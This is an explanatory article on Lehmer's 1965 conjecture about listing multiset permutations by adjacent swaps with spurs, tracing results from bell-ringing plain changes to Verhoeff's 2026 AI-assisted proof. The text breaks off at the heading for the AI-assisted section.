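# Lehmer's 1965 permutation conjecture and its proof by Tom Verhoeff with AI help (2026)

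## Listing every arrangement by swapping neighbours

Lehmer's permutation conjecture belongs to combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and ordering finite collections. In 1965 the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer conjectured that one can go through all the ways of lining up a set of coloured objects, some of them alike, by swapping neighbours, with repeats only from detours of one step out and one step back. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, proved this in 2026 after about half a year of work with AI models. That September a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, started from scratch and found a different and much shorter proof within a couple of hours. Verhoeff (2026) published the short proof instead of the long one in *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs*.

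IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) opens with a picture of six dancers in a row. At each step, two neighbours swap places. If all six wear different outfits, they can go through every possible order exactly once, using a method English bell ringers worked out in the seventeenth century. If two wear green, two blue and two yellow, many of those orders look the same, and the dancers can no longer go through all the distinct ones without some repetition. Verhoeff first met the problem while choreographing a line dance.

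### Arrangements and the graph that connects them

An *arrangement* is a row of coloured objects in which objects of the same colour are indistinguishable. (Mathematical papers usually call it a "word" or "multiset permutation".) If digits stand for colours, 01331022 is an arrangement of eight objects in four colours. Its *signature* lists how many times each colour occurs, here (2,2,2,2). The order of the numbers in a signature does not matter, since renaming the colours makes no real difference.

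If a row has n objects, and the colours occur k₀, k₁, k₂, ... times, the number of arrangements is

n! / (k₀! k₁! k₂! ⋯),

where n! means n × (n−1) × ... × 1. To see why, take the dancers in green, blue and yellow, with signature (2,2,2), and pin a different number on each of them. There are now 6! = 720 orders. Take the numbers off again, and the two dancers in green could have stood either way round without anyone noticing, and so could the two in blue and the two in yellow. The 720 orders therefore fall into groups of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 that look identical, which leaves 720/8 = 90 arrangements. The numbers grow quickly. Twelve objects with signature (4,4,4) already have 34,650 arrangements.

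The *neighbour-swap graph* of a signature is a network of points and lines. It has one point for each arrangement, and a line joins two points whenever swapping two adjacent objects of different colours turns one arrangement into the other. Swapping two adjacent objects of the same colour changes nothing, so it gives no line. An arrangement therefore has as many neighbours as there are places in the row where the colour changes. For example, 01331022 has seven adjacent pairs, two of which (33 and 22) have matching colours, so it has five neighbours.

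A list that contains every arrangement once, with one swap between each entry and the next, is a route along the lines of this graph that visits every point exactly once, called a *Hamiltonian path*. If a line also joins the last point to the first, adding it to the route makes a *Hamiltonian cycle*. A computer can search for such a route in the graph of a small signature, but there are infinitely many signatures, so proving a theorem about all of them requires a method that works for any colour counts.

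### When all the objects are different

When every colour occurs once, a method for listing the arrangements by swapping neighbours has been known for about 370 years. A church bell on a full-circle mounting swings through a wide arc, so its ringer can control when it next strikes, and English ringers used this control to change the order of the bells from one round to the next. In *plain changes*, only one pair of neighbouring bells swaps places at each change. Ringers had the plain changes on four bells by about 1621, and historians trace the general method to an unpublished 1653 manuscript by Peter Mundy. Duckworth and Stedman offered "plain and easie Rules for Ringing all sorts of Plain Changes" on the title page of *Tintinnalogia* (1668), the first printed book on the subject, and a second book by Stedman in 1677 gave lists for up to six bells.

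Mathematicians came upon the method again three centuries later. Hale Trotter and Selmer Johnson found it independently and published it in 1962 and 1963. It is also implicit in a puzzle about beads on an abacus in an earlier book by Hugo Steinhaus, and for that reason it goes by the name of the Steinhaus–Johnson–Trotter method. For three objects it gives

123, 132, 312, 321, 231, 213.

The largest object, 3, starts at the right and moves left one place at a time: 123, 132, 312. It has reached the end of the row and can go no further, so the other two objects swap, which gives 321. Then 3 travels back to the right: 231, 213. One more swap, of 2 and 1, leads back to 123, so the list is a Hamiltonian cycle. (The graph here is a hexagon, and the method simply walks around it.)

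The same back-and-forth works for any number of objects, because each list grows out of the one before. Suppose there is already a list for three objects, and add a fourth, 4, at the right-hand end. It sweeps left through the first entry of the old list:

1234, 1243, 1423, 4123.

With 4 at the edge, no other object separates 1, 2 and 3, so the next step of the old list, from 123 to 132, is still a swap of neighbours and gives 4132. Then 4 sweeps right, giving 1432, 1342 and 1324. The next old step, from 132 to 312, gives 3124, and so on.

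The new list contains every arrangement of the four objects exactly once. Crossing out the 4 in any of them leaves an arrangement of three, which occurs exactly once in the old list, and during its sweep the 4 stands in each of the four possible places exactly once. The six sweeps of four arrangements therefore make all 24. Because six is even, the 4 finishes where it began, on the right, at 2134. The swap that closes the old list, from 213 to 123, then closes the new one by turning 2134 into 1234. The same argument extends the list to five objects, then six, and so on for any number.

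Another method produces the same list without needing the shorter one. Each step moves the largest object that can swap with a neighbour without repeating an earlier arrangement. From 312, moving the 3 would bring back 132, so the 2 moves instead, which again gives 321.

Lists of this kind are useful to programmers. *Combinatorial Gray codes* (Mütze, 2023) surveys the whole family, in which each item differs from the one before by some small change. Gray codes are named after Frank Gray, a physicist at Bell Labs, whose 1953 patent describes a way to list all strings of zeros and ones so that only one digit changes at a time. Ordinary binary counting lacks this property, since the step from 0111 to 1000 changes all four digits.

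A program that has to examine every arrangement can save work if each one differs from the last by a single swap of neighbours. Suppose it compares all orders in which a van might visit ten addresses, and the distance between two addresses is the same in both directions. Swapping two neighbouring stops replaces at most two legs of the route, so the program can correct the previous total instead of adding up the whole route again. Producing the next order also takes little work. In the list for four objects, 18 of the 23 swaps just move the 4 by one place, and the share of such easy steps grows with the number of objects. In 1973, Gideon Ehrlich devised a version of the Steinhaus–Johnson–Trotter method that needs only a fixed amount of time for every step, however long the row is.

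### What repeated colours change

The method depends on every swap producing something new. Paint the objects 1 and 2 in colour 0 and the object 3 in colour 1, and the list for three objects turns into

001, 010, 100, 100, 010, 001.

Every arrangement now occurs twice, and the middle swap does nothing because it exchanges two identical objects. In this case, keeping only the first half of the list fixes both problems. The graph for signature (2,1) consists of three points in a line, and the first half of the list is a Hamiltonian path through them. The graph has no Hamiltonian cycle because no edge joins its two ends.

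With two objects in each of two colours, no repair is possible. The signature (2,2) has 4!/(2! 2!) = 6 arrangements, few enough to write out the entire graph:

| Arrangement | Its neighbours |
|---|---|
| 0011 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 0011, 1001, 0110 |
| 1001 | 0101, 1010 |
| 0110 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1010 | 1001, 0110, 1100 |
| 1100 | 1010 |

The arrangements 0011 and 1100 have one neighbour each, since the colour changes only once along the row. Mütze notes, as one of the simplest obstacles, that a graph containing a point with only one neighbour has no Hamiltonian cycle, because a cycle must enter and leave every point by different lines. A Hamiltonian path might still exist, but it would have to start at one of these two arrangements and end at the other, because passing through a point also requires two lines.

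So we can start the path at 0011. It must then go to 0101, and from there to either 1001 or 0110. If it goes to 1001, it must continue to 1010, the only unvisited neighbour of 1001. From 1010 it can go to 1100, where it ends without visiting 0110, or to 0110, where it ends without visiting 1100 because both neighbours of 0110 have already been visited. If the path goes from 0101 to 0110 instead, the same argument applies with the roles of 0110 and 1001 exchanged, so no Hamiltonian path exists.

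What the graph does have is a cycle through the four arrangements in the middle of the table, 0101, 1001, 1010, 0110 and back to 0101. It looks like a square with a tail at each of two opposite corners: 0011 hangs off 0101, and 1100 hangs off 1010. A walker going around the square can visit each of the two by stepping out to it and straight back:

0101, **0011**, 0101, 1001, 1010, **1100**, 1010, 0110, and back to 0101.

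A detour like this, one step out and one step back, is called a *spur*. A spur revisits the arrangement where it begins. The tour above has two spurs, so it takes eight swaps, whereas a Hamiltonian cycle would have taken six. A walk that need not return to its start can use fewer spurs by beginning at the end of a tail. For example, the walk 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1010, 0110 visits all six arrangements with only one spur.

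Lehmer conjectured that no signature requires any kind of repetition other than spurs. For the six dancers in three colours, the illustration in IO+ shows a closed tour of 96 steps, with 84 of the 90 arrangements on the main cycle and the other six at the tips of spurs. The need for detours is harder to see here, because the arrangement 001122, at the tip of one spur, has two neighbours and the argument used for 0011 no longer applies. Ruling out a Hamiltonian path requires counting the even and odd arrangements.

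### What it means to check a proof in Lean

Besides the written proof, there is a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the argument, and the software checks that each step follows from earlier steps, theorems in Lean's library or basic axioms. Anyone who wants to postpone a step can write "sorry" in its place. Lean flags these gaps, and a complete proof has none. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that such proof-checkers let mathematicians break a problem into small chunks and put the solved pieces back together, confident that each is correct.

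Lean cannot determine whether the theorem in the file is the one that people had in mind, so human readers still have to check that. *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*, a July 2026 piece by adambspencer about a different AI proof, describes their job as shrinking from "check every step" to "check the fine print". For Lehmer's conjecture, the fine print is the definitions of an arrangement, a swap and a spur. If the Lean file had allowed swaps between objects that are not adjacent, for example, every step could have passed the check, but the theorem would have been about a different graph.

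## 1965: Lehmer's conjecture and why detours are unavoidable

Derrick Henry Lehmer (1905–1991) was a number theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the first mathematicians to use electronic computers for research. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which decides whether certain very large numbers are prime, is partly named after him. In 1960 he published a survey of methods for listing permutations by computer, and in 1965 he published "Permutation by Adjacent Interchanges" in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Trotter and Johnson had recently dealt with rows of distinct objects, and Lehmer also considered rows in which some objects are alike.

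### What Lehmer conjectured

Visiting all the arrangements is easy if repetition is allowed. Swapping neighbours can sort any row, so a walker can get from any arrangement to 001122, and from there to any other. For the six dancers in three colours, 89 lines of the graph can connect all 90 arrangements without forming a loop. Walking along each of these lines once in each direction visits every arrangement in 178 steps, but passes through many of them several times.

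Lehmer conjectured that far less repetition is enough. He proposed that, for every signature, the neighbour-swap graph has a walk that visits every arrangement exactly once, except that it may visit some arrangements twice to make spurs. He called such a walk an "imperfect" Hamiltonian path. The arrangement where a spur begins and ends is its *base*, and the one at the far end is its *tip*.

This wording rules out several kinds of detour. A walker may not make two spurs from the same base, because that would mean visiting the base three times. The walker also may not go out two steps and come back the same way, because the arrangement after the first step would then occur twice without being the base of an ordinary spur from the main route. Every spur needs its own base and tip, so at most half of the arrangements can be tips.

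The walk need not return to its starting point. With signature (4,1), the five arrangements form a line:

00001, 00010, 00100, 01000, 10000.

Walking from one end to the other visits each of them once. Returning to the start passes through the middle three again. The second visit to 00100 would not belong to a spur, so no closed walk of Lehmer's kind exists here.

People sometimes shorten the conjecture to the claim that swapping neighbours can produce all the arrangements, each exactly once. That claim is false, as the signature (2,2) has already shown. IO+ does mention the detours but describes them as "predetermined", which is not part of the conjecture either. As Verhoeff points out, Lehmer specified neither which arrangements should be the tips nor how few spurs the walk should have. (The name "Lehmer's permutation conjecture" is Verhoeff's own.)

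### Even and odd arrangements

Some signatures need detours for a reason similar to one in chess. Every knight's move changes the colour of the square it stands on, so a tour that ends where it began visits as many white squares as black ones. The arrangements also split into two classes, and every swap leads from one class to the other.

To define the classes, we count *inversions*. An inversion is a pair of objects, not necessarily adjacent, in which the left one has the larger number. For example, 021102 has five inversions. The first 2 forms three, with the two 1s and the second 0, and each 1 forms one with the second 0. An arrangement is *even* if it has an even number of inversions and *odd* otherwise, so 021102 is odd.

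Swapping two neighbours of different colours changes the number of inversions by exactly one. The swapped pair either becomes an inversion or stops being one. Any third object stays on the same side of both, so every other pair keeps its order. For example, swapping the 1 and the 0 in places four and five of 021102 gives 021012, which reduces the number of inversions from five to four. Each step of a walk therefore leads from an even arrangement to an odd one or vice versa.

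A Hamiltonian cycle alternates between even and odd arrangements and returns to where it began, so there must be equally many of each. A Hamiltonian path can start and end in the same class, so the two counts can differ by one. If the difference is larger than one, neither a cycle nor a path can exist.

### Pairing off the arrangements

One method works for all signatures at once, without counting the inversions in every arrangement. It divides the row into *dominoes*. Places one and two form the first domino, places three and four the second, and so on, with one place left over if the length is odd. A domino is *mixed* if its two colours differ and *double* if they are the same. A *stutter* is an arrangement in which every domino is double, such as 001122. If the length is odd, a stutter has a single object left at the end, as in 00112.

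Every arrangement that is not a stutter has at least one mixed domino. Swapping the two objects in the first mixed domino from the left gives the arrangement's partner. For example, 001221 consists of the dominoes 00, 12 and 21. The first mixed one is 12, so the partner is 002121. Applying the rule to 002121 gives back 001221, because the first domino is still double and the second is still mixed. The rule therefore pairs up all the non-stutters. Since partners differ by a single swap of neighbours, each pair has one even and one odd arrangement.

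A rule that undoes itself in this way is called an *involution*. Verhoeff credits this one to Frank Ruskey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. The rule shows that exactly half of the non-stutters are even.

The stutters have no partners, and all of them are even. To see why, take two doubles of different colours, such as 11 and 22. There are four ways to choose one object from each. If 11 comes first, none of the four choices is an inversion, and if 22 comes first, all four are. A double and a single object at the end similarly give either no inversions or two. Adding up numbers that are all 0, 2 or 4 gives an even total. Therefore,

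number of even arrangements − number of odd arrangements = number of stutters.

The graph for (2,2) is small enough to check by hand. 0101 is paired with 1001, and 0110 with 1010, which leaves the stutters 0011 and 1100 unpaired. Four of the arrangements are even and two are odd, a difference of two.

Counting the stutters takes little work. If two or more colours occur an odd number of times, there are none, because each of those colours would leave an object without a match and a stutter has room for at most one. Otherwise, treat each double as a single tile. A stutter is then an arrangement of the tiles, and the formula for counting arrangements applies to it, with every colour count halved and rounded down. For (2,2,2) there are three different tiles, which gives 3! = 6 stutters:

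001122, 002211, 110022, 112200, 220011, 221100.

This also shows when parity rules out a Hamiltonian path. Suppose at most one colour count is odd and at least two colours occur more than once. Then there are at least two colours of tile, and so at least two stutters. The even arrangements therefore outnumber the odd ones by at least two, and no Hamiltonian path exists. Ko proved the same restriction in *Generation of Permutations of Multisets* (1986), a master's thesis that Ruskey supervised, using a recurrence for the difference between the numbers of even and odd arrangements.

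When there are only two colours, a list with no repeats requires both colour counts to be odd, apart from trivial cases in which one colour occurs at most once. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Eades, Hickey, Read Adjacent Interchange Combination Generation*, Hough and Ruskey state this condition for strings of zeros and ones, which must have even length and an odd number of ones.

A signature can have equally many even and odd arrangements and still have no Hamiltonian cycle. The signature (3,3) has no stutters, so it has ten arrangements of each parity, but 000111 has only one neighbour, and a cycle cannot pass through it.

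### Why the dancers need 96 steps

The six dancers have 90 arrangements, six of which are stutters. The other 84 form 42 pairs, so there are 42 + 6 = 48 even arrangements and 42 odd ones.

The pairs are easy to count separately. The first domino is mixed in 72 of the 90 arrangements, which gives 36 pairs. In another 12, the first domino is double and the second is mixed, which gives six more. If the first two dominoes are both double, the last two dancers must match as well, and the arrangement is a stutter. A direct count of inversions leads to the same totals. The numbers of arrangements with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12 inversions are

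1, 2, 5, 7, 11, 12, 14, 12, 11, 7, 5, 2, 1.

Adding every other number, beginning with the first, gives 48, and the rest add up to 42.

Even and odd arrangements alternate, so any closed walk that visits all 48 even arrangements must also make at least 48 visits to odd ones, for a total of at least 96 steps. Only 42 odd arrangements exist, so at least six of the visits to them must be repeats.

The closed tour in Verhoeff's illustration of the dancers has 96 steps, the fewest possible. Its main cycle takes 84 steps, and the six spurs, which lead to the stutters, add two steps each. Each spur goes from an odd arrangement to an even one and back, and the return is one of the six repeated visits.

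The same calculation works for any signature. If s of the N arrangements are stutters, then (N + s)/2 of the arrangements are even, so a closed walk needs at least N + s steps. The table gives this minimum for several signatures.

| Signature | Arrangements | Stutters | Even | Odd | Least possible steps in a closed walk, by parity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (2,2) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| (2,2,1) | 30 | 2 | 16 | 14 | 32 |
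| (2,2,2) | 90 | 6 | 48 | 42 | 96 |
| (3,2,2) | 210 | 6 | 108 | 102 | 216 |
| (3,3,2) | 560 | 0 | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| (4,4,4) | 34,650 | 90 | 17,370 | 17,280 | 34,740 |

For twelve dancers in three colours, with four of each, parity requires only 90 repeats, or about one for every 385 arrangements. The difficult part of the problem is proving that a walk with so few repeats exists, which the parity argument does not do.

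### A walk that does not return

A walk that doesn't have to return to its start can have five repeats instead of six. If it starts and ends at even arrangements, it needs only 47 visits to odd arrangements between the 48 even ones, for a total of 95 visits, or 94 steps. As with (2,2), the walker can do this by starting at the tip of a spur and stopping just before reaching the spur's base again.

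Lehmer's problem also appears in Knuth (2011), in *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume reference work by the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth. It is Exercise 53 of Section 7.2.1.3, in Volume 4A. Knuth includes an open walk of 94 steps for the signature (2,2,2), and it is short enough to print here in code. Start at 001122, and let each digit give the place of the left-hand object in the next swap, so that 2 means swapping the objects in places two and three. If A stands for the digits 45352542345355 and B for the same digits backwards, the entire walk is

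234535432523451 A 42 B 51 A 42 B 51 A 4.

The first four swaps turn 001122 into 010122, then 011022, 011202 and 011220. Repeating a swap undoes it, so a spur appears in the code as the same digit twice in a row. Each A ends with 55 and each B begins with 55, so there are five spurs. The first spur goes from 102021 to 102012 and back.

The five tips, 102012, 120210, 210120, 201021 and 021201, are all even, but none is a stutter. The walk starts at one stutter and passes through the other five without a detour. Parity therefore determines how many repeats are necessary but not where they must occur, and the stutters, which Verhoeff chose as the tips in 2017, are only one possible choice.

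Knuth rated the exercise M46. The "M" marks a problem that requires more mathematics than most readers of a programming book would need. The numbers run from 00, for a question that a reader should be able to answer immediately, to 50. An exercise rated 20 might take a quarter of an hour, and one rated 40 could serve as a term project. Exercises rated 46 or higher are open research problems, and Knuth gave higher numbers to those that had resisted more approaches. Lehmer's problem therefore had the lowest rating for an unsolved problem.

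## 1984 to 2024: the cases proved and the case left open

Parity rules out a Hamiltonian path when fewer than two colours have odd counts, unless the graph is a line or a single point. Mathematicians first settled the signatures with at least two odd counts, in 1984 for two colours and in 1992 for any number. Results on the signatures that need spurs came only in the 2010s.

### Two colours

Peter Eades, Michael Hickey and Ronald Read proved in "Some Hamilton Paths and a Minimal Change Algorithm" (1984) that two colours always have a Hamiltonian path if both counts are odd. The smallest example that isn't just a line is (3,3), with 20 arrangements. One path through them is

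000111, 001011, 010011, 100011,
100101, 100110, 010110, 001110, 001101, 010101, 011001, 101001, 110001, 110010, 101010, 011010,
011100, 101100, 110100, 111000.

The route has to run between the two sorted arrangements, 000111 and 111000, because each has only one neighbour. The first line contains the arrangements that end in 11, the second those that end in 01 or 10, and the third those that end in 00. Nearly every later proof divides the problem in a similar way. Fixing the last one or two objects leaves a shorter row, for which a route may already exist.

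The two sorted arrangements are also the only obstacle to a cycle here. *On a long cycle in the graph of all linear extensions* (1995) proves that if both counts are odd and at least three, removing the two sorted arrangements leaves a graph with a Hamiltonian cycle. For (3,3), that cycle visits the other 18 arrangements.

### Merging two cycles into one

Dividing the arrangements by their last objects produces several separate routes that then have to be connected, usually by *gluing*, a technique Verhoeff credits to Grzegorz Stachowiak.

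Take four different objects. The arrangements that end in 4 form a hexagon, since 1, 2 and 3 can go through their six orders in front of it. The arrangements that end in 3 form another hexagon. In one place the two run side by side:

```
... 1324 --- 1234 --- 2134 --- 2314 ...    (ending in 4)
              |        |
... 1423 --- 1243 --- 2143 --- 2413 ...    (ending in 3)
```

The lines of a graph are its *edges*. The edge from 1234 to 2134 and the edge from 1243 to 2143 are *parallel*, because two further edges, the vertical ones in the drawing, connect their ends. To glue the hexagons, remove the two parallel edges and use the vertical ones instead. Each hexagon with an edge missing is a path through six arrangements, and the vertical edges connect the two paths into a single cycle:

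1234, 1324, 3124, 3214, 2314, 2134, 2143, 2413, 4213, 4123, 1423, 1243, and back to 1234.

The other two hexagons, whose arrangements end in 2 and in 1, can be attached to the first at the edges 1324–3124 and 2314–3214. This gives a Hamiltonian cycle through all 24 arrangements.

Gluing many cycles together can go wrong in two ways. Two gluings may need the same edge, which the first one removes. A gluing may also involve two edges that already lie on the same cycle, and the exchange can then split that cycle in two. To avoid this, the gluings should connect the cycles like the branches of a tree, without loops, so ten cycles need exactly nine gluings. Verhoeff traces this pattern to "Gray codes for reflection groups" (1989) by John Conway, Neil Sloane and Allan Wilks, who studied similar lists for symmetry groups built from mirror reflections.

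### Two or more odd counts

Stachowiak's main result appeared in "Hamilton Paths in Graphs of Linear Extensions for Unions of Posets" (1992). A poset, or partially ordered set, is a set of objects with rules about which come before which others, and a linear extension is a line-up of the objects that obeys those rules. Rows with repeated colours can be described this way. The dancers in each colour are numbered and must stand in that order from left to right, so green 1 stands somewhere to the left of green 2. There are no rules between different colours. Each arrangement of colours then corresponds to exactly one linear extension. Ruskey's "Generating Linear Extensions of Posets by Transpositions" (1992) refers readers to Stachowiak's article for extensions of its results, particularly for swaps of neighbours.

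Stachowiak proved that the neighbour-swap graph has a Hamiltonian cycle when there are three or more colours and at least two of them occur an odd number of times. The only exceptions are the signatures (2k,1,1), in which one colour occurs an even number of times and two others occur once each. Their graphs have a Hamiltonian path but no Hamiltonian cycle.

Much of the argument relies on one of Stachowiak's lemmas. Max Opperman, a student at Eindhoven who later programmed these constructions, states it in the program's documentation, *core package*. Suppose a group of more than two objects has an even number of arrangements and a Hamiltonian path. If we add any objects in new colours, the larger graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

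The lemma applies to two colours with odd counts, unless both counts are 1. Their arrangements have a Hamiltonian path by the 1984 theorem, and the number of arrangements is even because none of them is a stutter. Adding the remaining colours then gives a cycle. For example, the path through the 20 arrangements of (3,3) guarantees a cycle through the 560 arrangements of (3,3,2).

If every odd count is 1, the starting group needs at least three colours. Three colours that occur once each are enough, since their arrangements form a hexagon. If only two colours occur once, the group also needs a colour with an even count, so its signature is (2k,1,1). This group has a path and an even number of arrangements, so the lemma gives a cycle if there is a fourth colour to add, but it does not cover the case with only three colours.

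The path for (2k,1,1) comes from another of Stachowiak's constructions. For (2,1,1), sort the 12 arrangements by how many 0s stand to the right of both the 1 and the 2:

| 0s at the right-hand end | Arrangements |
|---:|---|
| 0 | 1002, 0102, 0012, 0021, 0201, 2001 |
| 1 | 1020, 0120, 0210, 2010 |
| 2 | 1200, 2100 |

In each row of the table, the 1 moves right until it reaches the 2, they swap, and the 2 moves left. The first two rows connect at both ends, from 1002 to 1020 and from 2001 to 2010, so they form a cycle of ten arrangements. The two arrangements in the last row can follow as a tail if we open the cycle:

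1002, 0102, 0012, 0021, 0201, 2001, 2010, 0210, 0120, 1020, 1200, 2100.

When the number of zeros is odd, the rows pair off exactly, and gluing the pairs gives a Hamiltonian cycle. With 2k zeros, there are 2k + 1 rows, so pairing them leaves one over. This explains why the method produces no cycle for (2k,1,1), but another method might still have found one.

### Why (2k,1,1) has no cycle

To rule out every method, divide the arrangements into two halves according to whether the 1 stands to the left or to the right of the 2. The only way to get from one half to the other is to swap the 1 and the 2 while they are adjacent. For (2,1,1), three edges do this:

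0012–0021, 0120–0210, 1200–2100.

A cycle has to cross between the halves an even number of times. This isn't a contradiction yet, because it could cross twice and leave one of the three edges unused. Stachowiak gave the original proof that no cycle exists, and Verhoeff found a short one that also uses the parity of the arrangements. The half in which the 1 comes first consists of

- four even arrangements: 0012, 0120, 1002 and 1200;
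- two odd arrangements: 0102 and 1020.

All three crossings begin at an even arrangement in this half, so a Hamiltonian cycle would have to enter and leave the half at even arrangements. Even and odd arrangements alternate along the cycle, so each visit would cover one more even arrangement than odd ones. The half has two more even arrangements than odd ones, so the cycle would have to visit it exactly twice. Two visits would require four crossings, but there are only three, so no Hamiltonian cycle exists.

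The same argument works for 2k zeros. In the half where the 1 comes before the 2, those two digits never form an inversion, so replacing the 2 with a second 1 leaves the number of inversions unchanged. The half then becomes the set of all arrangements of (2k,2), where the even arrangements outnumber the odd ones by the number of stutters. There are k + 1 stutters because the pair 11 can be any of the k + 1 pairs. The crossings still begin at even arrangements, since each 0 to the right of an adjacent 1 and 2 forms two inversions with them. A Hamiltonian cycle would therefore need k + 1 visits to this half and 2k + 2 crossings. Only 2k + 1 crossings exist, because an adjacent 1 and 2 can stand in only 2k + 1 places among the zeros, so a Hamiltonian cycle is impossible.

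A path has more freedom because it can start in one half and end in the other. The path for (2,1,1) above does this and uses all three crossings.

### Stutters as the tips of spurs

By 1992, mathematicians knew exactly which signatures have a Hamiltonian path. Verhoeff's "The spurs of D.H. Lehmer" (2017) addressed the other signatures, using the stutters as the tips of the spurs. Removing the stutters leaves the *non-stutter graph*, which has equal numbers of even and odd arrangements, so parity no longer rules out a cycle.

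This choice works only if every stutter has a neighbour that can serve as its base. When there are at least two colours, every stutter has one, because somewhere in the row two dominoes of different colours are next to each other, or the last domino is next to a single object of another colour. Swapping the two objects at that border gives a non-stutter. For example, swapping the second and third objects of 001122 gives 010122.

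Two stutters also must not share a base, and they never do. Stutters with a common neighbour would be only two swaps apart, but any two stutters are at least four swaps apart. To get from 0011 to 1100, for example, each 0 has to move from the left of both 1s to the right of both. That reverses the order of four pairs of objects, and a swap of adjacent objects reverses only one pair. In a longer row, two different stutters must have at least one pair of doubles in opposite orders, so getting from one to the other takes at least four swaps.

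A Hamiltonian path or cycle in the non-stutter graph is therefore enough to prove Lehmer's conjecture for a signature. A walker can follow that route and step out to each stutter once, from a base that no other stutter uses. The problem is now to find a route without repeats, to which methods such as gluing apply.

Verhoeff answered it completely for two colours. The non-stutter graph always has a Hamiltonian path, and it has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when both counts are even. The proof constructs routes for longer rows from routes for shorter ones. With (4,2), there are 15 arrangements, of which 000011, 001100 and 110000 are stutters. The four non-stutters that end in 1 form the path

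000101, 001001, 010001, 100001,

and the eight that end in 0 have the path

100010, 100100, 101000, 011000, 010100, 010010, 001010, 000110.

Swapping the last two objects leads from the end of each path to the start of the other, so the two paths form a cycle of 12 arrangements. Adding the three stutters as spurs gives a closed walk of 18 steps, the fewest that parity allows.

If one of the two counts is odd, a sorted arrangement makes a cycle impossible. For (3,2), the arrangement 00011 isn't a stutter, so it stays in the graph, but it has only one neighbour.

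Verhoeff then proposed the *reformulated conjecture*, that the non-stutter graph has a Hamiltonian cycle for every signature with at least two colours, except in two families: two colours with at least one odd count, and (2k,1,1). The graphs in both families have a Hamiltonian path. This conjecture is stronger than Lehmer's, which would already follow if every non-stutter graph had a Hamiltonian path.

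Signatures with two or more odd counts have no stutters, so Stachowiak's theorem already covered them. That left signatures with three or more colours and at most one odd count. Stachowiak's method doesn't apply directly to these, because the non-stutters generally aren't the linear extensions of any poset.

### Separate cycles that cover everything

For the remaining signatures, Verhoeff proved a weaker result, that a set of separate cycles can visit every non-stutter exactly once. For example, six dancers with signature (2,2,2) have 84 non-stutters, which can be grouped by their last two dancers.

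If the last two match, the four before them have signature (2,2), and their non-stutters form a square. There are three such squares, one for each colour the last two can have.

If the last two differ, say with colours 1 and 2, the four in front have signature (2,1,1). Their arrangements have no Hamiltonian cycle, but a path runs through all 12. This path occurs twice, once with the last two coloured 1, 2 and once with them coloured 2, 1. The two copies form a cycle of 24 if we follow the first, swap the last two dancers, follow the second backwards, and swap the last two again. The three pairs of different colours give three such cycles. Together with the three cycles of 4, they form a cover of six cycles with 3 × 4 + 3 × 24 = 84 arrangements.

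Combining the six cycles into one takes five gluings. The first uses the square whose strings end in 22, which contains the edge 010122–100122. Swapping the fourth and fifth digits at both ends gives the parallel edge 010212–100212. This edge lies on one of the cycles of 24 if we use the path for (2,1,1) given earlier, which begins 1002, 0102. Gluing the square to that cycle along these two edges produces a cycle of 28.

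The choice of path matters, though. Another Hamiltonian path for (2,1,1) is

1002, 1020, 1200, 2100, 2010, 2001, 0201, 0210, 0120, 0102, 0012, 0021.

It never steps between 1002 and 0102, so the cycle made from it lacks the edge this gluing needs. Verhoeff found 16 pairs of parallel edges among the six cycles of the cover for (2,2,2), so one missing edge would hardly matter in this example. A proof for all signatures must show that suitable edges are always available and that different gluings don't need the same ones. Stachowiak's theorem is of limited help because it proves that a cycle exists but doesn't specify its edges.

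### The student projects and the gap in the 2024 thesis

The family (2k,2,1) belongs to the open case and needs separate treatment. When the last object has the colour that occurs twice, the objects before it have signature (2k,1,1), and therefore this part of the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. In *Generating all possible permutations with a minimal fixed restriction of any multiset* (2013), a bachelor project that Verhoeff supervised, van Duijnhoven gave a direct construction for the family. Verhoeff's 2017 article sketches another, which builds up from smaller cases but does not spell out the final gluing step.

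Other Eindhoven students worked on related questions. Van Heck returned to the case of two colours in *An alternative method and implementation for the generation of a Hamiltonian path* (2016). Another bachelor thesis under Verhoeff, *Constructing shortest covering walks of neighbour-swap graphs* (2019), was about visiting every point in as few steps as possible.

Opperman tried to prove the entire conjecture in a master's thesis, "Proving Lehmer's conjecture" (December 2024), by merging Verhoeff's separate cycles. Opperman also wrote a program that takes a signature, such as 4,2,1, constructs the separate cycles, connects them, and inserts the stutters as spurs. The program includes a new way to construct cycles when exactly two counts are odd. Stachowiak had already proved that these cycles exist, but a new construction can give the control over particular edges that merging requires.

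However, Verhoeff explains in the 2026 article that the proof in the thesis is incomplete, because some of its gluings need edges that Opperman hadn't shown to be available. In one step, Opperman confuses a required edge with a different edge guaranteed elsewhere in the thesis. If we remove the last two objects, the arrangements joined by the required edge end in a colour with an even count, while those joined by the guaranteed edge end in a colour with an odd count.

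This doesn't mean the conjecture is false or that the program produces incorrect cycles. Anyone can check a finished cycle by going through its arrangements one by one. But that confirms the conjecture only for that cycle's signature, and the thesis was supposed to prove it for all of them.

At the end of 2024, the known results were as follows.

| Signature | What was known | Source |
|---|---|---|
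| Three or more colours, each occurring once | Hamiltonian cycle | Bell ringers; Steinhaus, Johnson and Trotter |
| Two colours, both counts odd | Hamiltonian path, no cycle | Eades, Hickey and Read, 1984 |
| Two colours, one count odd and one even | Path through the non-stutters, no cycle | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Two colours, both counts even | Cycle through the non-stutters | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Three or more colours, at least two odd counts, except (2k,1,1) | Hamiltonian cycle | Stachowiak, 1992 |
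| (2k,1,1) | Hamiltonian path, no cycle | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| (2k,2,1) | Construction in a bachelor project, and a published sketch | van Duijnhoven; Verhoeff, 2017 |
| All others with three or more colours and at most one odd count | **Open**; separate cycles cover the non-stutters | Verhoeff, 2017 |

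## December 2025 to September 2026: the long proof written with AI assistance

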